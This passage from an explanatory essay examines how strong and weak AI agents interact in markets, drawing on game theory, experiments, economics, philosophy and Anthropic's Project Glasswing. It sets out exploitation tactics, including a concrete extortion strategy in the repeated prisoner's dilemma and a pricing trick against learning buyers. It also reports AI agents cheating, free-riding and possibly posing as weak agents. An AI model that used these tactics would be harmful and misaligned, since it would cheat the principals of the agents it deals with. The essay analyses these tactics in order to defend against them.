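One sophisticated player saves a single round in the first case and ten in the second. Real groups with offsetting prices did better than predicted. About 70% of the players moved to the new equilibrium immediately, which supports the idea that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes are costly.

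To correct prices, sophisticated players also need to be numerous enough and able to sell what they think is overpriced. In one trading experiment that Fehr and Tyran describe, two rational traders out of six were enough to bring prices close to their correct values, but only a quarter of the groups had two. In another, naive traders overvalued an asset and largely determined its price, because the others could sell only the units they already held. Similarly, a strong purchasing agent that thinks flour is overpriced can stop buying, but it can't sell flour that its principal doesn't have, so the weak agents' orders may keep the price high.

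Sophisticated investors sometimes do better by buying into a bubble. Hoare's bank knew that shares were overvalued during the South Sea bubble of 1720, but it bought them anyway and earned more in two years than in the previous 20. Other people's buying made buying more attractive to the bank, since it could expect to sell to somebody even more optimistic.

Several of the experiments with AI agents fit this distinction. In Vaid's networks, cheating led to more cheating. Johnson's charging stations should be the offsetting case, because an agent that expects a crowd should stay away, but more sophisticated agents made the overloading worse when stations were scarce. If all the agents make the same prediction, they all come or all stay away, so none of them offsets the others. The models of human markets assume that sophisticated players can anticipate both each other and naive players, which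 may be harder for agents that are learning at the same time.

### Extortion in a repeated game

A player can also exploit another's ability to learn. When two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, each can base its next move on the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can use this to force an unequal split, whatever the other does.

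With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner makes sure that, on average,

its score − 1 = 3 × (the other player's score − 1)

The 1 is what each gets if both always defect, so the extortioner gains three times as much as its opponent from any cooperation. One strategy that achieves this remembers only the last round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the extortioner did and 7/26 if only the other player did. If both defected, it defects again. The long-run averages are:

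| How often the other player cooperates | Other player's score | Extortioner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Against an extortioner, a player that simply adapts, repeating whatever raises its own score, will learn to cooperate every time. It then gets 1.09 points a round less than the 3 that each player would get from mutual cooperation. The extortioner gains 0.73 of those points, and neither player gets the remaining 0.36.

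A player that understands the situation can refuse by defecting until the extortioner offers better terms. While it defects, it loses 0.91 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.73. This works only if the extortioner can change its strategy, and giving in is still the best reply to a fixed program.

Extortion therefore doesn't require a strong model. The strategy above needs only four probabilities and a memory of one round, so it fits in a few lines of code. A simple agent with a fixed strategy could extort a far more capable one that adapts to its partner, as reasoning models tend to do. For this kind of exploitation, sticking to a fixed strategy may be more useful than intelligence.

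Extortion does badly when it becomes common. If two extortioners meet, each tries to get three times the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing. They end up defecting forever, which the mathematics site The Aperiodical calls a "rut", and each scores 1. Suppose everyone else always cooperates, scoring 3 with each other and 1.91 with an extortioner. Then extortion pays better than cooperation only while fewer than 4 in 9 players are extortioners. At that point both groups average about 2.5 points, compared with the 3 everyone would get without extortion.

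*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that extortioners do very well in head-to-head contests but poorly in large evolving populations, where more generous strategies replace them. This is somewhat reassuring for an open market in which agents meet many partners and their owners copy whatever works, but less so for a bakery with only one supplier within reach.

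### Selling to a buyer that learns

A seller can also take advantage of a buyer that learns from experience. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2018) studies buyers that use *no-regret* learning, which guarantees that, over a long period, they do about as well as they would have done with the best single rule, such as always bidding the same amount. This guarantee can still leave a buyer with no gain, because the best single rule may be never to buy.

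A simplified example shows how a seller can use this. A sack of flour costs a wholesaler $20 and is worth $36 to a bakery, whose agent keeps buying as long as its purchases from the wholesaler have been worthwhile in total. The wholesaler charges $28 for the first 50 sacks, and the bakery gains $400. The wholesaler then raises the price to $44. The bakery now loses $8 on every sack, but the agent keeps buying because the total gain is still positive. After another 50 sacks, the bakery's total gain is zero and the wholesaler has made $1,600, which is the entire surplus. The agent has done no worse than if it had never bought anything, so it has no regret in the technical sense.

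The trick is more powerful when the value of flour varies, since a wholesaler that knew flour was always worth $36 could just charge $36. Suppose a sack is worth $36 to the bakery on half of all days and $25 on the others, and only the bakery knows which kind of day it is. At a fixed price of $25, the wholesaler earns $5 a day. At $36, it sells only half the time and earns an average of $8 a day. The total surplus averages $10.50 a day. Braverman and colleagues prove that, over enough rounds, a seller can get arbitrarily close to the total surplus if the buyer uses one of several standard algorithms that favour whatever has done best on average in the past.

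They also prove that a better learning algorithm exists, against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price. So only some learning algorithms have this weakness. In the flour example, the automatic profit check that Liang and Xu recommend would also prevent the loss. A language-model agent won't follow a standard algorithm exactly, but if it chooses suppliers by their average past rating, it could fall for much the same trick.

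### Unequal pricing technology

When sellers differ in capability, the less capable one doesn't necessarily lose. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers, some of which could change their prices much more often than others. The faster retailers tended to charge less for the same products. In Brown and MacKay's model, however, shoppers face higher prices than they would if all the sellers set prices at the same time.

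The slower seller knows that if it cuts its price, the faster one will respond before the cut has won many customers. It has less reason to cut, so it sets a higher price. The faster seller then undercuts that price slightly but still charges more than it otherwise would.

Suppose two wholesalers sell slightly different flours. Each sells 12 sacks an hour if both price at cost. Each then sells 2 fewer sacks an hour for every dollar it charges above cost, and 1.5 more for every dollar its rival charges above cost. The table compares the outcomes when both set prices at the same time and when one can react to the other's price.

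| | Same speed | Slower wholesaler | Faster wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin per sack | $4.80 | $5.74 | $5.15 |
| Profit per hour | $46.08 | $47.35 | $53.09 |

Both wholesalers gain at the bakeries' expense, the faster one much more, although neither has defected on the other or made any agreement. The slower wholesaler also has little reason to catch up, since equal speed could bring back the lower profits in the first column. In the bargaining experiments, by contrast, the gap in capability mostly moved money between the two principals whose agents were dealing with each other.

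Better purchasing agents force these prices down in Varian's model, but Armstrong describes a case in which they don't. Suppose two wholesalers with identical flour both charge $36, and each will start a price war if the other undercuts it. When more buyers are sophisticated, undercutting wins more customers at first, but the price war that follows is also fiercer. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so whatever the share of sophisticated buyers, the high price can last if the wholesalers value a dollar in the next period at 50 cents or more today. For pricing software that can respond within the hour, the next period is so close that a dollar then is worth nearly a dollar now. If two such programs settle on $36, giving every bakery a stronger agent won't make the flour cheaper.

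## Whether strong agents should subsidise weak ones

A stronger agent for every bakery may do nothing for the price of flour, but a weak agent's mistakes also cost the agents it works with, and their principals may want to pay to prevent them. A *subsidy* means that a strong agent or its principal bears a cost so that a weak agent does better or does less harm. It can take three forms:

- The strong agent does some of the weak agent's work, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it kept cleaning a river that others had almost stopped cleaning.
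- The strong side pays to improve the weak agent, for example with a better model or a checking tool.
- The strong agent offers better terms than the weak one could have won. A wholesaler's agent that could get $34 for a sack of flour might charge $28, or point out that an order for 200 sacks looks like a mistake.

Doing the weak agent's work costs something every time, while an improvement can last. A lower price is only a transfer.

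### When a subsidy pays for itself

Suppose a subsidy costs c and prevents a loss of L, and a share s of that loss would have fallen on the strong agent's principal. The principal gains if

s × L > c

but everyone together gains if L > c. A $200 check that prevents a $1,000 loss is worth making, but the strong side will pay for it only if more than 20% of the loss would have been its own.

If the wholesaler's agent queries the mistaken order for 200 sacks, the wholesaler gives up $1,800 in margin and saves the bakery $5,400. The wholesaler would have borne none of the bakery's loss, so it needs another reason to query the order. A normal order of 20 sacks earns it $200, so querying the mistake pays if the bakery would otherwise take more than nine normal orders elsewhere.

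The strong side has more reason to subsidise the weak one when the weak agent limits everyone's result. In the database example, two agents each check half of the database, and a round costs $2 for the strong agent and $10 for the weak one. Both stop after three rounds. A fourth round by both would be worth $6.25 to each principal, so the weak agent's principal would need at least $3.75 to agree. The strong agent's principal can afford to pay up to $4.25 after covering its own extra round. If it pays $4, each side ends up 25 cents better off.

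A better tool that cut the weak agent's cost to $5 a round would lead it to do the fourth round without being paid. The strong agent's principal would gain $4.25 and the weak agent's principal $16.25. If the tool costs $10, the strong agent's principal won't buy it alone, but the weak agent's principal should. The strong agent's principal may only need to tell them that the tool exists.

The case for a subsidy is weaker when the strong side can change partners. In Kremer's model, a chain of strong agents gains as much from replacing a weak member as from making it as reliable as the replacement, so it won't pay more for the improvement than a replacement would cost. Also, if the wholesaler buys its haulier a better agent, the haulier may use it to negotiate higher rates or to work for a rival.

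### Help that replaces effort

Now suppose the strong agent can also check the weak agent's half of the database, at its usual $2 a round. It adds a fourth round to both halves for $4, and its principal gains $2.25. But once the weak agent's principal learns that the strong agent will fill any gap, it can tell its own agent to do nothing. The strong agent then does all eight rounds. The table shows what each principal nets, with the strong agent's first:

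| | Weak agent does three rounds | Weak agent does none |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong agent helps** | $83.75, $63.75 | $77.75, $93.75 |
| **Strong agent doesn't help** | $81.50, $57.50 | $0, $0 |

In either column, the strong agent does better by helping, and the weak agent does better by doing nothing if it expects help. This is *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The strong agent's principal is $3.75 worse off than if its agent had never been able to help.

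The outcome is unfair but not wasteful. The two principals together net $32.50 more than they did without help, because the strong agent does the checks for a fifth of the price. If the weak agent's principal paid $20 for this service, both principals would be better off than without it. Moral hazard does more damage when the weak agent's effort is hard to replace, for example when only the weak agent can see what is on the shelves.

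The economist James Buchanan called this trap the *Samaritan's dilemma* in 1975. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* distinguishes two forms of it. In the active form, the helper prefers to help whatever the recipient does, as in the database example. In the passive form, the helper would rather not help someone who is working, so the recipient has to stop working to get help. A weak agent could do the same by neglecting a job until a stronger agent steps in.

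A helper can escape the Samaritan's dilemma by refusing to help until the recipient does its part, but refusing hurts the helper too. While the database is down, the strong agent's principal loses the $77.75 it would have netted by giving in. According to an account in ProMarket, Buchanan thought that people had become too soft to bear such short-term losses and lacked what he called "strategic courage". *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* shows formally that the more altruistic the helper is, the less likely it is to show this courage. A model trained to be helpful may therefore be a poor choice for deciding when to refuse.

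Buchanan's remedies were to announce rules in advance and to hand the decision to somebody who must follow them. Software makes this easy, since a short program could release the strong agent's fourth round only after the log shows three rounds by the weak agent. The weak agent's principal would then net $63.75 if its agent works and nothing if it doesn't. But the strong agent's principal may override the rule when the database is about to fail, and the program can't distinguish a lazy agent from one that has broken down.

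Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's effort. In a hypothetical example, a farming family that works four hours a day may cut back to two if it gets more food than it needs. If it gets a tractor and training instead, it may work eight hours if it has spare land, but without the land it may rent out the tractor and work less. The tool that halves the weak agent's costs is like the tractor for a family with spare land, because it leads the agent to do more checks. In Sescon's data on Philippine households, larger transfers generally went with fewer hours of work, but among the hardest workers they went with more.

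### Fast and slow computers in file-sharing networks

Software programs subsidised one another long before language models existed. In 2000, people used the Gnutella network to fetch files directly from each other's computers without having to share anything in return. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) sampled the network's traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of the computers that shared files returned nearly half of all responses. Free-riding was about equally common across internet domains, which tend to differ in connection speed, so slow connections don't seem to have been the main cause.

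Adar and Huberman warned that Gnutella might collapse. Five years later, *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reported that the network's overall performance was getting worse. But the models in *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* suggest that such networks can work well despite a lot of free-riding.

BitTorrent, a later system, tried to solve the problem by making computers trade. Computers downloading the same file send each other the pieces they already have. Each one sends data mainly to those that have recently sent it data the fastest, and to a few chosen at random so that newcomers can get started. *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) found that fast computers still gave much more than they received. They took a long time to find equally fast partners, and they sent many partners more than was necessary to get data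 back. A computer that sent a partner 100 kilobytes a second could have cut this to 15 and been only about 1% less likely to receive anything in return. The paper compares the effect to a progressive tax, since computers that gave more also received more, but not in proportion.

They then wrote BitTyrant, a program that looks for the least it can send each partner and still get data back. If a partner keeps sending data for three rounds, BitTyrant sends it 10% less. If the partner stops, BitTyrant sends it 20% more. In tests on 114 real groups of downloaders, the median download was 1.72 times as fast as with the ordinary program.

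When all 350 computers in a test network used BitTyrant but still gave away their spare capacity, downloads became faster on average, so giving less in return for the same data did not in itself hurt the group. The group was hurt when fast computers also withheld capacity that did not speed up their own downloads. The average download time then rose from 314 to 733 seconds for a slow computer, and from 108 to 190 seconds for one with a capacity of 100 kilobytes a second.

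Slow users therefore depended on a large subsidy that nobody had decided to give. It came from the default settings, and Piatek and colleagues conclude that BitTorrent worked well because most people used the software unmodified. Opus 5.5's cleaning may be just as fragile. A principal who notices it might be able to end it with one line of instructions, and a company that sold agents with that line built in could end it across a whole market.

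Subsidising weak agents also encourages strong ones to pose as weak. Piatek and colleagues point out that a fast BitTorrent user could pose as many slow ones and collect free data under each identity. A user could also reconnect under a new name to erase a record of taking more than they gave. BitTorrent programs could limit both tricks by tracking network addresses. Such tricks may be harder to limit in a market for AI agents, because a strong model can imitate a weak one's clumsy messages and its owner can easily start more copies.

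One defence is to give help that is useful only to weak agents. A tool that catches arithmetic mistakes is of little use to an agent that doesn't make them, while cheaper flour benefits every buyer.

### Whether a few givers lift the rest

A subsidy can also be meant to set an example, since other agents may give more if one always gives generously. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested this in 108 sessions of a public goods game, each with ten agents and ten rounds. In each session, zero, one or two agents were simple programs that gave everything they had every round. The others ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, which are now old models. The pot tripled each round, and agents carried their winnings into the next.

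Without any givers, agents typically started by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and in the baseline condition this fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one giver almost stopped the decline, and adding two produced a rise of about 1 point a round. Showing everyone's individual contributions helped about as much as adding one giver.

But the other agents don't seem to have become more generous. With two givers in the group, they contributed about 4 points less relative to what they expected from others. The experimenters then had each agent play one round with nine strangers and no givers. Agents that had played alongside givers generally contributed no more than those that hadn't. GPT-4.1 was an exception, but only after playing with two givers and public contributions. Perhaps the agents were partly matching the group's average, which rises automatically when two members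 always give 100%.

The givers' principals may lose from this arrangement. Each token in the pot becomes three, and the giver gets back a tenth of that, so it loses 0.7 tokens for each one it gives. To break even, it must induce the others to give about 2.3 more tokens for each of its own. The study left the givers out of its analysis, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

Adding more programmed agents can also backfire, according to a mathematical model by Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*. The ordinary members of their network play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who score well. Programmed agents sit at random points in the network and never change their behaviour. The more effective kind rewards cooperation with cooperation and punishes defection with defection. Suppose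 cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, and everyone has k neighbours. Cooperation becomes more common than defection once the share of these programmed agents exceeds

((c/b) × k − 1) / (k − 1)

If everyone has four neighbours and a cooperator gives up half of what the other player gains, the share of programmed agents must exceed one third. In the simulations, cooperators gave up a smaller fraction, for which the formula gives a minimum of about 5%, but cooperation peaked when programmed agents made up 40–50% of the network. Adding programmed agents up to that level protects cooperators from defectors. Adding more separates cooperators from each other and leaves defectors with fewer cooperators to copy.

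Filling almost half a network with helpers would be expensive, and the model leaves out what they cost. Its ordinary members also follow a much simpler rule than a language model would. The model is therefore better evidence that a network can have too many helpers than that 40% is the right share for a real market. The programmed agents also punish defectors, whereas the givers in the experiment by Hu, Jiang and colleagues rewarded free-riders as much as anyone else.

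### Whether the strong owe more when others do less

The strong side might have a duty to subsidise the weak side even if it gets back less than it gives. Philosophers discuss such duties using a case from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and any one of the ten adults on the shore could save them all. Each adult ought to save one child, but nine of them walk away. Philosophers disagree about how many children the last adult must save.

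In 2000, the philosopher Liam Murphy argued for a limit of one. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, explain the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The duty to help belongs to a group, made up of everyone in a position to help.
2. Each member owes only a fair share of what the group owes.
3. A fair share is what the member would have to do if everyone did their part.
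4. A member's fair share doesn't grow when others refuse to do theirs.

It follows that the last adult may stop after saving one child.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. If five adults leave, the group could recalculate and ask each of the remaining five to save two children. To avoid this, Murphy has to fix everyone's share at a particular moment. Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue that any choice of moment is arbitrary, since the adults may arrive at the pond at different times.

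David Miller offers another reason for the limit. People who don't do their share are moral agents and remain responsible for it, so it would be wrong to pass that share on to somebody else. But people don't usually think they may ignore a victim just because someone else is to blame.

Karnein in 2014 and Stemplowska in 2016 argued that a person can owe more than a fair share. Stemplowska's *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share* argues that this duty to take up the slack can be enforced under some conditions. The basic argument is that a drowning child has a claim on anyone who can save them without unreasonable sacrifice, and that another adult's leaving does not weaken that claim. The last adult must therefore keep helping until the sacrifice becomes unreasonable.

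This is unfair to the last adult. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, blames the unfairness on the people who left, not on the duty to rescue, and holds that they wrong both the children and the adult who has to do their work. Karnein thinks this unfairness may entitle the rescuer to compensation but doesn't reduce the duty to rescue. Keith Horton argues in *Fairness and Fair Shares* that the extra demand is unfair, and he gives the unfairness more weight the more of other people's work the rescuer does.

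Compensation becomes complicated when several people fail to do their share. Finley imagines six drowning children and three adults, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One adult saves three and the others do nothing. Each idle adult can say that even if she had saved two children while the other stayed idle, the rescuer would still have had to save three. Finley replies that both added to the rescuer's burden, so the rescuer can complain about both. The same reply would work against a group of free-riding agents that each pointed to the others.

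Karnein and Stemplowska's position is more convincing when lives are at stake, such as when a weak agent handles a hospital's medicine orders or helps to run a water supply. It doesn't imply that a wholesaler owes a bakery cheap flour, because the duty concerns people in serious need, and a bakery that pays $34 instead of $28 isn't.

### When the weak agent can't do its share

Now suppose that the nine adults want to help, but a fallen tree has blocked their way from the start. For Karnein and Stemplowska, this makes little difference to how many children the last adult must save. It matters a lot to Murphy's argument, because the nine were never in a position to help, so the group has only one member and her fair share is all ten children. The two sides disagree about defection, but they can agree that the strong may have to do more when the weak can't help.

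Ability can also affect how much each side should do when everyone helps. In one of Finley's examples, a swimmer who can save two children as easily as another can save one has a duty to save two. By the same reasoning, the strong side should do more of a vital shared task from the beginning, and it has no complaint against a weak side that does all it can.

But an agent's inability may result from its principal's choice. A bakery that uses a model too weak for the job to save 60 cents is more like the adults who walk away than the ones behind the tree, while a clinic that can't afford a better model is like the ones behind the tree.

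These duties would fall on principals and developers, since an agent has no money of its own to give. When an agent does another agent's work, its own principal pays, perhaps without having agreed to. The principal should therefore decide how much help its agent gives. Developers have a different responsibility, because they decide how every copy of a model behaves by default and can improve a weak model for all its users at once. A developer that sells a model for work it knows the model can't do has a stronger duty than a bystander, because it helped cause the problem.

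### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave organisations that defend widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. They were also expected to share what they learned with each other where they could.

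The recipients were organisations rather than weak AI agents, but they faced the same problem because their existing defences might not withstand attackers with stronger models. The programme also combined all three kinds of subsidy. Anthropic searched for flaws on behalf of volunteer programmers, gave defenders a better tool, and at first charged them nothing for it.

Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also had a more direct interest. It scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and acknowledges that much of its own infrastructure relies on them. The free period may also have attracted future customers, though Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason.

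The condition for a self-interested subsidy gives a sense of scale. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. If the programme prevented 1% of that for one year, it would save $5 billion for at most $104 million. But Anthropic would recover the full $104 million from avoided losses only if about 2% of them would have been its own. (Its real costs were probably lower, since a dollar of free usage is likely to cost the company less than a dollar to provide.)

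In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, chosen for the harm an attack on them could do to others. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. This is a sensible precaution against impostors, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

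The early results show that a subsidy can move the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of fixes is low partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had only recently begun, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes. But many maintainers are volunteers, and the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* had already described them as under more stress than ever. By contrast, businesses that used another Anthropic tool to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

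Free bug reports gave the maintainers more work than they could handle. One might expect from the Samaritan's dilemma that free help would make them lazy, but it did not, because a report is useless until somebody acts on it. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them.

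## Whether strong agents should police weak ones

Free bug reports help maintainers who want to fix flaws, but they don't stop a supplier's agent from taking payment and never delivering. *Policing* means checking, punishing or excluding agents that fail or defect. A strong agent is an obvious candidate because it can check others' work with little effort, and they may lose a lot if it refuses to deal with them. But it first has to work out whether the other agent failed or defected.

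### Telling failure from defection

Suppose a bakery's strong agent buys from 100 weak sales agents. Ninety are honest but fail to make 10% of their deliveries by mistake, and ten are cheats that deliberately skip half of theirs. If the bakery places one order with each, it can expect nine deliveries to go missing by mistake and five through cheating. A seller that misses a delivery therefore has only a 5 in 14 chance, or 36%, of being a cheat, so an agent that punishes sellers after one missed delivery will usually punish an honest one.

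Waiting for more evidence helps. If the same seller misses two deliveries in a row, the chance that it is a cheat rises to 74%, and after three it is 93%. The competence of the honest sellers also matters. If they failed to make only 1% of deliveries, a single missing one would point to a cheat with 85% probability. One missing delivery is therefore good evidence of cheating only if the agent rarely makes mistakes. A rule that treats strong and weak agents alike will punish honest weak ones ten times as often as honest strong ones.

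Punishing an honest failure can sometimes help, since a fine may persuade the seller's principal to buy a better agent. But the agent itself can't do better, and a principal who never learns why orders have fallen won't change anything.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

The simplest way to police a regular partner is *tit for tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. It won both of the prisoner's dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for computer programs around 1980. But *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) explains that tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. The table shows what happens when player A defects by mistake in the first round, with A's points listed first. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

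| Round | Both play tit for tat | Both play contrite tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

With ordinary tit for tat, B punishes A in the second round, A retaliates in the third, and so on. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake can restore cooperation or lead to constant mutual defection. Over a long enough game, even a tiny error rate lowers both players' average to 2.25 points, the same as if they chose at random.

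*Contrite tit for tat* ends the feud by keeping track of which player is at fault. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing. It regains it by cooperating and accepting one punishment without retaliating. The punisher stays in good standing throughout. Over the two rounds, each player gets 5 points instead of 6, so they share the loss from the mistake equally.

*Generous tit for tat* is simpler. It always repays cooperation with cooperation, and it also forgives a defection with probability q. Nowak and Sigmund worked out in 1992 how high q should be. The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* give their formula:

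q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Here R is the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting alone (5) and S for cooperating alone (0). The first term is 1/3 and the second 1/2, so the player should forgive one defection in three.

Each term is the forgiveness rate above which one way of cheating earns more than steady cooperation. A player that always defects gets 5 points when its partner forgives and 1 when it doesn't. If the partner forgives half the time, that averages 3, the same as cooperating. Another player alternates between cooperating and defecting. It gets 5 points when it defects, because its partner is returning its last cooperation. When it then cooperates, it gets 3 points if the partner forgives the defection and 0 if not. This averages 3 if the partner forgives a third of the time, and 3.25 if the partner forgives half the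 time.

At a forgiveness rate of 1/3, a strategic defector therefore does no better or worse than if it cooperated. If it alternates between cooperating and defecting, it still averages 3 points a round, but its forgiving partner's average falls to 2.17. The partner also bears the loss from honest mistakes. At this rate, one mistake leads to an average of two retaliations, counting both sides, and the pair loses 3 points. The player that made the mistake breaks even on average, so the other player bears the whole loss.

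Contrition divides the losses more fairly, but it works only if both players agree on what happened. If one wrongly believes the other has defected, the retaliation starts again. A weak agent that doesn't realise it sent the wrong order won't see why its partner is punishing it, and will retaliate. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that generosity works very well with players that have not adapted to errors, and that contrition works even better with players that have. A strong agent dealing with unfamiliar weak ones should therefore probably rely on generosity, and save contrition for partners with which it shares a reliable log.

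How much an agent should forgive also depends on which other agents it meets. When Nowak and Sigmund started with 100 random strategies, most of their simulations ended in near-constant defection. The exceptions were simulations whose starting strategies included one close to strict tit for tat. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the simulation. Defectors did well at first, but tit for tat had nearly wiped them out by the 250th generation. Tit for tat was then replaced by strategies that forgave about 10% of defections, then 20%, and finally 30%. When Grim let players meet only their neighbours, the best rate of forgiveness rose to about 2/3.

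This suggests that a market full of cheats needs strict police, who should become more lenient as cheats become rare. But even a good forgiving strategy doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) found one cooperative equilibrium, led by a strategy called Forgiver, and two uncooperative ones, one where everybody always defects and another where nobody ever forgives.

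### Who pays for punishment

A tit-for-tat player punishes by withholding cooperation, which works between two players. In a group, an agent that stops contributing to the common pot hurts everyone, so the agent needs a way to punish only the free-rider. Doing so usually lowers the punisher's own payoff.

In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would pay that cost. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. When the groups changed every round, people contributed about 19% of their money without punishment and 58% with it. When the groups stayed together, the figures were about 38% and 85%.

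In a second experiment, published in 2002, each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four group members. A player who kept all 20 was therefore 12 tokens better off than one who contributed them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, so five tokens of punishment more than cancelled the gain from free-riding.

If the free-rider then contributed everything in the next round, each of the other three would get 8 tokens more. A lone punisher would end up 3 tokens ahead, and the two bystanders 8 each. Fehr and Gächter removed the punisher's gain by making sure nobody met the same person twice. About 84% of participants still punished someone at least once in six rounds, and most punishment went from above-average contributors to below-average ones.

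People seem to punish partly because free-riding makes them angry. An AI agent that only maximises its principal's profit would leave punishment to others, which is called *second-order free-riding*. The gains from punishment also take time to exceed the losses. In 2008, Gächter and two colleagues compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly left groups better off only in the longer games. Agents that meet only once may lose more from punishing each other than they gain in cooperation.

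One solution is *pooled punishment*, in which members pay in advance into a fund for punishing free-riders. This costs money even when everyone behaves. If five agents each pay $20 and punishing a free-rider directly would cost $10, the fund is cheaper only if it covers more than ten cases. But a fund makes it easy to see who hasn't paid. When members punish each other directly and everyone is cooperating, nobody can tell who would shirk the job of punishing. Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a 2010 model and found that pooled punishment prevails only if it also punishes members who don't pay into the fund.

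### When the strong do the punishing

Often one punisher is enough, which makes punishment a best-shot task. Suppose three agents would each gain $10 if somebody punished a cheat, and punishing costs $4. Each would prefer that another agent do it. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each punishes with a probability of 37%, and the cheat goes unpunished 25% of the time. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*.

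Now suppose that one agent is strong and can punish for $2. The obvious solution is for the strong agent always to do the punishing. Its principal then nets $8, and the other two net $10 each. If those two each paid the strong agent's principal 67 cents, all three would net $9.33.

But in another equilibrium, the strong agent punishes only 11% of the time and each weak agent 55%, because the weak agents expect the strong one to punish rarely. We can't tell from theory alone which equilibrium will occur. In *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment* (2013), Wojtek Przepiorka and Andreas Diekmann ran an experiment in which one person was enough to punish a wrongdoer. When the costs of punishing differed, people tacitly left the job to the member with the lowest cost. This made punishment both more effective and cheaper for the group.

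The biologist Steven Frank reached a similar conclusion about animals in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996). In his model, members of a group can spend resources on policing, which suppresses selfish competition and benefits the whole group. Small differences in resources can produce large differences in policing, with stronger members often spending their entire surplus on it while weaker ones contribute nothing. For example, if three members have 100 units each and a fourth has 120, the fourth may do all the policing with its extra 20.

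Both results concern who bears the cost of punishing an agent that deserves it. They don't show that strong agents will choose the right targets. A strong agent that loses little by punishing can also easily punish a rival, and it may itself be the free-rider, as o1-mini often was in groups without sanctions.

### Mechanisms tested on language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of making cooperation pay for agents that care only about their own score. They used six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Each model played with and against every other. The mechanisms were:

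- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get new partners every round and see those partners' recent records. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as "cooperate if everyone has delegated, otherwise defect".
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, such as a fine for defecting.

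For the last two, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 if it gains at the others' expense. Gemini 3 Flash, here with reasoning, was among the best overall, and GPT-4o, from 2024, was the worst. The last column shows the average after a simulated market in which users kept switching to the models that scored best.

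| Mechanism | Average of all six | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | Average after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.26 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
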